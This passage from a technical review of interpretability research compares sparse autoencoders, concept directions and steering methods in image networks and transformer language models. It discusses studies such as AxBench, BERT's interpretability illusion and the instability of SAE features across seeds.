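The researchers checked the measure on 100 small models that represent 20 features with five units, where they could calculate a reference value from the weights. The SAE estimates correlated with this reference at 0.94. In another small network, the estimate levelled off as the SAE grew if the penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept rising, because the SAE split single features into ever finer pieces.

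The measure also separates superposition from polysemantic units in practice. According to earlier research, dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, makes units more polysemantic because the network has to store each feature in several places. But dropout reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the duplicates take up space that other features could have used.

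The main experiment tested whether adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial examples, reduces superposition. Earlier work had proposed that interference between features makes networks easy to mislead, which implies that it should. The results were mixed. In small networks for recognising digits or clothes, the number of effective features as much as doubled when there were only two classes, and fell by up to 60% when there were ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold.

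The finding is evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability, although the researchers could not explain some exceptions to the pattern. It is weaker evidence of how many features a network has. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their numbers only to compare networks analysed with the same settings, since a different SAE would shift all the results. They did not apply the measure to InceptionV1 or any other network trained on ImageNet.

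### Separate directions for reading and writing

Describing a feature may take two directions, because the direction that best detects it can differ from the direction in which it moves the activations, as with concept activation vectors. An SAE can represent the first in its encoder and the second in its decoder, but some designs, including the one Bereska and colleagues used, force the two to be the same.

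Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn both directions without labels and without trying to reproduce the activations. Their method has three parts, which they train together:

1. It fits a set of linear detectors to the activation vectors at individual image positions. Training favours detectors that give confident answers, and it favours solutions in which only a few detectors respond at each position.
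2. For each detector, it estimates the direction in which the activations move as the detector's output rises. It uses only positions where the detector responds. If it used all positions, a direction for cars would also contain "not tree", because a patch that shows a car rarely shows a tree.
3. It shifts the activations to a point where every detector is undecided and rewards directions for which the network's class prediction is then as uncertain as possible. This is meant to steer the search towards features that affect the output.

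On artificial data with three known concepts, the method recovered both kinds of direction almost perfectly. The researchers then applied it to the last convolutional layer of five image and video classifiers, using Broden images without their labels, and named the detectors afterwards with Network Dissection. The table compares the layer's own units with an equal number of directions learned by one version of the method.

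| Network | Precision, units | Precision, learned | Recall, units | Recall, learned | Influence, units | Influence, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| VGG-16 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

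Precision is the share of a detector's responses that fall on its labelled concept, and recall is the share of the concept that the detector finds. The learned detectors were more precise in every network, though only slightly in VGG-16. Net2Vec had already found combinations of units that match concepts better than single units do, but it needed concept labels to fit them, while this method does not.

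A variant with perpendicular detectors helps show how much of the gain a rotation could provide. In ResNet-18, average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, was 0.43 for the units, 0.47 for 448 perpendicular detectors and 0.52 when the detectors didn't have to be perpendicular. The differences are modest, but they suggest that rotated axes account for only part of the mixing in this layer. The method never searched for more directions than there were units, so it can't show that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

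The unsupervised detectors had low recall throughout. In ResNet-18, their recall was only about 0.20, compared with 0.60 for detectors trained with labels, though their precision was nearly as high as the trained detectors' 0.84. In a closely related version, combining the unsupervised detectors that shared a label raised recall from 0.20 to 0.35. Each had apparently captured a different part of the concept, so a detector named "car" may cover only some kinds of car.

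The learned directions influenced the network's predictions no more than the units did, except in VGG-16. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a clean direction affects a few classes, while a mixed one affects many. This is plausible, because the measure averages over all classes, which would hide an effect as narrow as that of the bed unit in the earlier ablations. Like a TCAV score, the measure also counts only the sign of each effect. A second version of the method, which shifts the activations only along the writing directions, did better on a different test. In EfficientNet, it raised the number of directions with a significant effect on at least one class from 107 to 673, out of 1,120.

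The researchers checked that the two directions in a pair belong together by altering images to make a detector respond more strongly and recording how the activations changed. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that change.

### From directions back to circuits

Finding better directions was meant to make the weights interpretable again. If **a** is a direction in one layer, **b** is a direction in the next and *W* holds the weights between the layers, then **b**ᵀ*W***a** is the weight between the two features, ignoring any ReLU in between. Researchers could then trace a circuit through features instead of units. Gorton mentions such circuits in language models as a promising line of research but does not trace one in InceptionV1.

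Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by how much evidence they need. Showing that a feature can be read from a layer takes little evidence. It takes more to show that its direction has been identified correctly, that the reconstructed activations can replace the originals without changing the network's behaviour, or that changing the feature affects the output through the proposed pathway. The strongest claim is that an explanation predicts the results of new interventions. The new curve directions have passed tests of whether they can be read from a layer, while the known curve units have passed more demanding tests, including the comparison with handwritten weights.

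Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Interpretable examples are therefore not enough to show that training has found the network's own features. Repeating the early-vision study with one of these near-random SAEs as a baseline would show how many of the new curve detectors depend on what the SAE learned.

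The study also ends at module 3b, before the layers where the problem is worst. The car detector is in module 4c and the cat-and-car unit is in 4e. An SAE trained on the layer after 4c should find a single direction for cars among the dog detectors, and that direction's largest incoming weight should come from the car unit. Removing the direction should lower the scores for car classes and leave the scores for dog breeds almost unchanged.

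## Whether the same limits appeared in transformer language models

Most of the limits found in image networks have some counterpart in transformers, but researchers usually noticed the parallel after the transformer results. A statement counts as a prediction only if it was published before the transformer result and is general enough to cover transformers. The best candidate is the argument, published by 2014, that the direction that detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. The main language-model studies do not present their results as tests of predictions from vision.

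### The coordinates of the residual stream

Network Dissection found that randomly rotating one AlexNet layer removed 80% of the concepts it had found there, which gave vision researchers a reason to study single units. This result could not show whether the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are also worth studying, because AlexNet's ReLUs give it a privileged basis and the residual stream has no such nonlinearity. The expectation that the stream's coordinates would mean little came from this difference in architecture rather than from experiments on images.

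The nearest equivalent of the rotation test is in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues. BERT is a transformer that turns a sentence into a set of vectors. The researchers collected the sentences that most activate individual coordinates of its last layer, and did the same for random directions. Annotators then looked for a pattern in each set of sentences. According to Shi and colleagues, the annotators found patterns in 80% of the sets for 25 coordinates, 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, and 14% of 29 sets of random sentences.

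BERT's coordinates were no easier to describe than random directions, which matches what Szegedy and colleagues concluded about image networks in 2013. Both studies relied on the strongest examples, which is a weakness because a direction's top images can be consistent even when its match over the whole dataset is weaker, as one rotated direction in AlexNet had shown. A measure that also counts misses, such as IoU, might distinguish BERT's coordinates from random directions where the annotators could not.

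In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) summarised each text by taking the highest value of each coordinate over all its tokens. Probes trained on these summaries did poorly, as the researchers had expected, because the coordinates are unlikely to be privileged.

Language-model researchers have therefore mostly looked for directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, trace the assumption that concepts are linear to several papers, including Alain and Bengio's work on probes and the TCAV paper. The use of directions thus comes partly from vision research, although neither paper predicted that a transformer's coordinates would be a poor basis. Learned directions do not always outperform neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were worse than neurons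 at separating geographic facts.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

An image classifier returns only class scores, so researchers could test a concept direction only by its effect on those scores. They can test a direction more directly in a language model by adding it to the residual stream as the model writes, which they call steering, and checking whether the text changes as intended. Among the vision experiments, only those on image generators allowed a similar test.

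In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods on both detection and steering. They used two layers from each of two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer they drew 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. They had another language model write texts that contained each concept, and used Gemma's ordinary answers as texts without it. Each method that needed training got 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included harder cases, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

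To test steering, the researchers had the Gemma model answer ten general instructions per concept. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any rating makes the score 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5.

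| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) | Steering win rate against SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE, latent chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

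The figures are averages over the four layers, and a tie counts as half a win. AUROC is another name for AUC, here on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. Pahde and colleagues had described the same gap for CAVs in 2022. A classifier's weights also cancel out whatever else varies between the examples, so a step along them changes more than the concept. Their argument came from a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Haufe and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen also cite that paper as a reason to take an SAE's features from its decoder rather than its encoder. The argument applies to linear models in general, including those used on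 transformers, so it can fairly be called a prediction of the gap, though not of its size.

The probe's low steering score shows that its direction is a poor one to steer along. It is not evidence that the models don't use these concepts, since prompting scored 0.894 on the same ones, which shows that the models can write about them. Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network was a clearer case of information that a probe could read but the network did not use.

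The detection scores also need caution, because a classifier that used only word counts, and nothing from inside the model, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues point out that this classifier exploits statistical biases in generated text. A direction that scores 0.94 on these texts is therefore only slightly better than counting words.

For SAEs, detection depended heavily on which latent was chosen. Choosing the latent whose existing label named the concept gave a score of 0.695, while choosing the one that worked best on the training examples gave 0.917, so most of the shortfall in detection came from the labels. Better selection did not improve steering at all, which is further evidence that the best detector of a concept need not be the best direction for steering.

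### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

SAE latents are supposed to correspond to concepts, so a probe that uses them should need fewer examples to learn a new concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, mainly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probe selects the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes, then fits a linear classifier to them. They compared it with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the model's activations.

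A comparison like this can favour SAEs by accident if the researcher tries many of them and reports the best. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

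SAE probes did no better in the difficult conditions where the researchers had expected them to help. They gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce (as few as two) or when one class was rare, and they did not beat logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. Similarly, a CAV's accuracy on one image collection poorly predicted how well it would transfer to another.

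A text is a sequence of tokens, so a probe's result also depends on which tokens it reads. Image researchers faced a milder version of this problem and often averaged over positions. Kantamneni and colleagues first read only the last token, and SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's highest value over the whole text, but the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. When the researchers gave the ordinary probes a learned weighting over all the tokens, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

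SAEs did better in one experiment on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three large language models labeled 1,000 of the sentences, and their vote differed from the original label on a quarter of them. On that quarter, a single SAE latent matched the vote considerably more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. Ordinary regression could still flag many of the suspicious labels, so the researchers did not consider this unique to SAEs. They also caution that probing is an indirect test, because even a model's true features might help a probe only slightly.

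Jørgensen and Hansen's paper, titled in reply to AxBench, defends SAEs on steering but does not address these probing results. It starts from the premise that the latents' existing labels, which language models wrote, may be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics. A latent that tends to be active in posts tagged "baseball" and not in others gets that label. They considered only tags with at least 50 posts and latents with a measurable effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

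On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench and far higher than SAEs did there. It did not match prompting. The settings were tuned on one layer and seven forums, but the method also worked on the other layer.

The result shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well. It is weaker evidence against AxBench, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which they had found a good latent, whereas each method in AxBench had to steer towards a concept chosen in advance. Their concepts may also be easier, since prompting scored higher with the new labels too. LoRA might have as well, but its reference score comes from the old labels. But they point out that SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting in how well the text included the concept, which easier labels alone would not explain.

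Dropping the requirement that a latent affect the output hardly lowered the study's steering scores. Latents chosen only because they detected a topic well therefore tended to influence that topic in the output as well. This unexpected result is more encouraging than the findings from vision networks.

### Correlated cues and the side effects of steering

In vision, a CAV could also encode a concept that often occurred with the intended one, as when the vector for red resembled the one for triangles. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar case in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, the generated texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Ordinary logistic regression had picked up the same cue. Training the SAE without labels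 did not prevent the problem, because the researchers used the flawed dataset to choose the latent.

SAEs can also mix related features during their own training. Shi and colleagues review two ways this happens, both described by Chanin and colleagues. In hedging, an SAE with too few latents may merge correlated features into one. In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of the function of a general one because this lowers the sparsity penalty.

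Suppose 10% of tokens are the word "short" and another 20% are other words that begin with S. If one latent represents the initial S and another represents "short", each with a strength of 1 when active, then "short" activates both latents and the other words activate only the first. The average penalty is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.4. If the direction for "short" also includes the direction for S, the S latent can stay off for that word. The reconstruction is still exact, and the penalty falls to 0.3 (or 0.34 if all directions must have length 1).

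A similar problem appeared in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", although another latent did. Removing that second latent sharply reduced the model's score for the correct first letter relative to other letters. Someone who steered or ablated only the S latent would miss words like "short". This only partly resembles the problem with CAVs, because the sparsity penalty causes it rather than a biased choice of examples.

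Steering also has side effects. For every steering method in AxBench, answers followed the instruction less well as the strength increased. In the earlier layers, even the concept rating rose at first and then fell. Similarly, using CAVs to correct vision networks had sometimes lowered their accuracy on ordinary images. A steering vector that has absorbed other concepts would add those to the text too, which could explain the worse answers. A simpler explanation is that a large step takes the activations outside their normal range. AxBench does not separate the two explanations. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than in products.

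How well steering works also depends heavily on the layer, as TCAV scores had. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference of means scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. But a TCAV score describes the effect of a tiny change in the activations, and steering makes a large one, so the vision results could not be used to predict how a steered model would write.

### Different seeds, different features

CAVs vary with which random images are drawn, whereas SAEs vary with their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only those weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least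 0.7 for each.

By this standard, two SAEs on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were still easy to describe, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An easily described latent may therefore not appear when the SAE is trained again.

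These SAEs were applied to the outputs of feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) instead studied the residual stream, using 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Shi and colleagues cite a higher figure, 94%, from Leask and colleagues' study of two small SAEs with 3,072 latents each.

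The figures are hard to compare because the studies used different models, layers and matching rules. SAE size probably explains part of the spread. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs, and their Llama SAE had 131,000 latents, compared with 16,384 in the GPT-2 study. SAEs with a penalty on the total size of the latents also overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest latents and set the rest to zero.

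*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contains a proof that suggests why TopK SAEs have so much freedom. Suppose the activations vary only along one direction **v**, and **u** is any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can use two latents with the directions

**d**₊ = cos θ **v** + sin θ **u** and **d**₋ = cos θ **v** − sin θ **u**

When both latents are equally active, the **u** parts cancel and the sum points along **v**. A second SAE can do the same with another perpendicular direction, **u**′. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, but if θ is 80 degrees, the cosine similarity between a latent of the first SAE and its counterpart in the second is only 0.03. To rebuild **v**, each latent needs a strength of about 2.9. A penalty on total size would therefore be far larger than if the SAE used **v** at a strength of 1. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and limits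 only the number of active latents. That fits the greater stability of SAEs with a size penalty, although real activations vary in many directions at once.

The unstable features matter less than their number suggests. They are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature. Removing the stable features still harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token prediction much more. The unstable features also occupied much the same subspace in every run, so different SAEs apparently represent the same region of activation space with different sets of axes. Claims about that subspace may therefore hold across seeds, even though a claim about a single unstable feature depends on the seed.

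More training data makes SAE features more reproducible, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that another training run would produce the same features.

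Nobody could have derived these results from the variability of CAVs, which comes from sampling and shrinks with more images. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between SAEs to a loss function with many local optima. Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis of CAVs also appeared in 2026, a year after Paulo and Belrose's paper. The remedies are similar, though. Kim and colleagues fitted each CAV many times and averaged the scores, and Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

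### What the highest activations show

In vision, the images that most activated a unit often made it look more specific than it was. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a case of this in BERT. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested that it encoded song titles. In another, of 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate.

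The researchers called this an interpretability illusion and advised testing every description on several datasets. The illusion arises partly because each dataset occupies only certain regions of BERT's activation space, and sentences close together in that space are similar. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore have something in common, which also explains why random directions looked as meaningful as coordinates.

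Fong and Vedaldi had warned in 2018 that the strongest activations favour easy cases, and Wattenberg and Viégas had worked on TCAV before the BERT paper. The vision work could have led someone to expect the illusion, but the BERT paper describes it as surprising, so it is hard to call the illusion a confirmed prediction.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, seems to point the other way. It found that in image and text transformers, the highest activations along a concept's direction are the most reliable sign that the concept is present. Many tokens that belonged to a concept had activations no higher than those of unrelated tokens. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the concept's tokens exceeded the level that 98% of unrelated tokens stay below. But most images with a concept had at least one token above that level.

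The researchers therefore treated a concept as present if any token exceeded a high threshold. On photographs from COCO, this gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83, against 0.69 for asking the model directly. On texts labelled with emotions, it gave 0.45, against 0.35 for the best alternative. Lowering the threshold to include more than the top 5–10% of a concept's activations made detection worse.

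Their explanation depends on attention, the step in which each token takes in a weighted average of information from the others. Suppose an attention head reads and writes along the concept's direction, and let *s*ᵢ be the activation of token *i* along it. In the simplest version, each layer changes it to

*s*ᵢ + λ Σ αᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ

where the weights αᵢⱼ are the softmax of γ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ over all tokens *j*, and λ and γ set the strength of the effect. Take 100 tokens, with one at 2, one at 1 and the rest at 0, and set λ and γ to 1. After one step, the top token is at 2.73, the second at 1.16 and the others at 0.03. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.57, and the gap between the second and the rest only to 1.13. The strongest signals pull away because they attend most to each other. After enough layers, attention settles on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences fade again.

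InceptionV1 and the other convolutional networks have no attention, so experiments on them could not have revealed this mechanism. A transformer also gave a clearer signal here than the results from vision networks suggested. A high threshold on AlexNet's best dog unit missed many images that contained a dog, while in the transformers a few tokens were usually enough to identify the image.

The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Goldberg and colleagues started with a named concept, fitted a direction to labelled examples, and measured how often a high activation correctly indicated the concept. The BERT annotators started with a coordinate and had to guess the concept from a handful of sentences. A high activation can be excellent evidence for "dog" in one set of photographs even if the same direction responds to something else in another set. The threshold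 also came from labelled data, so anyone using it on a new kind of text would have to check it again, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended.
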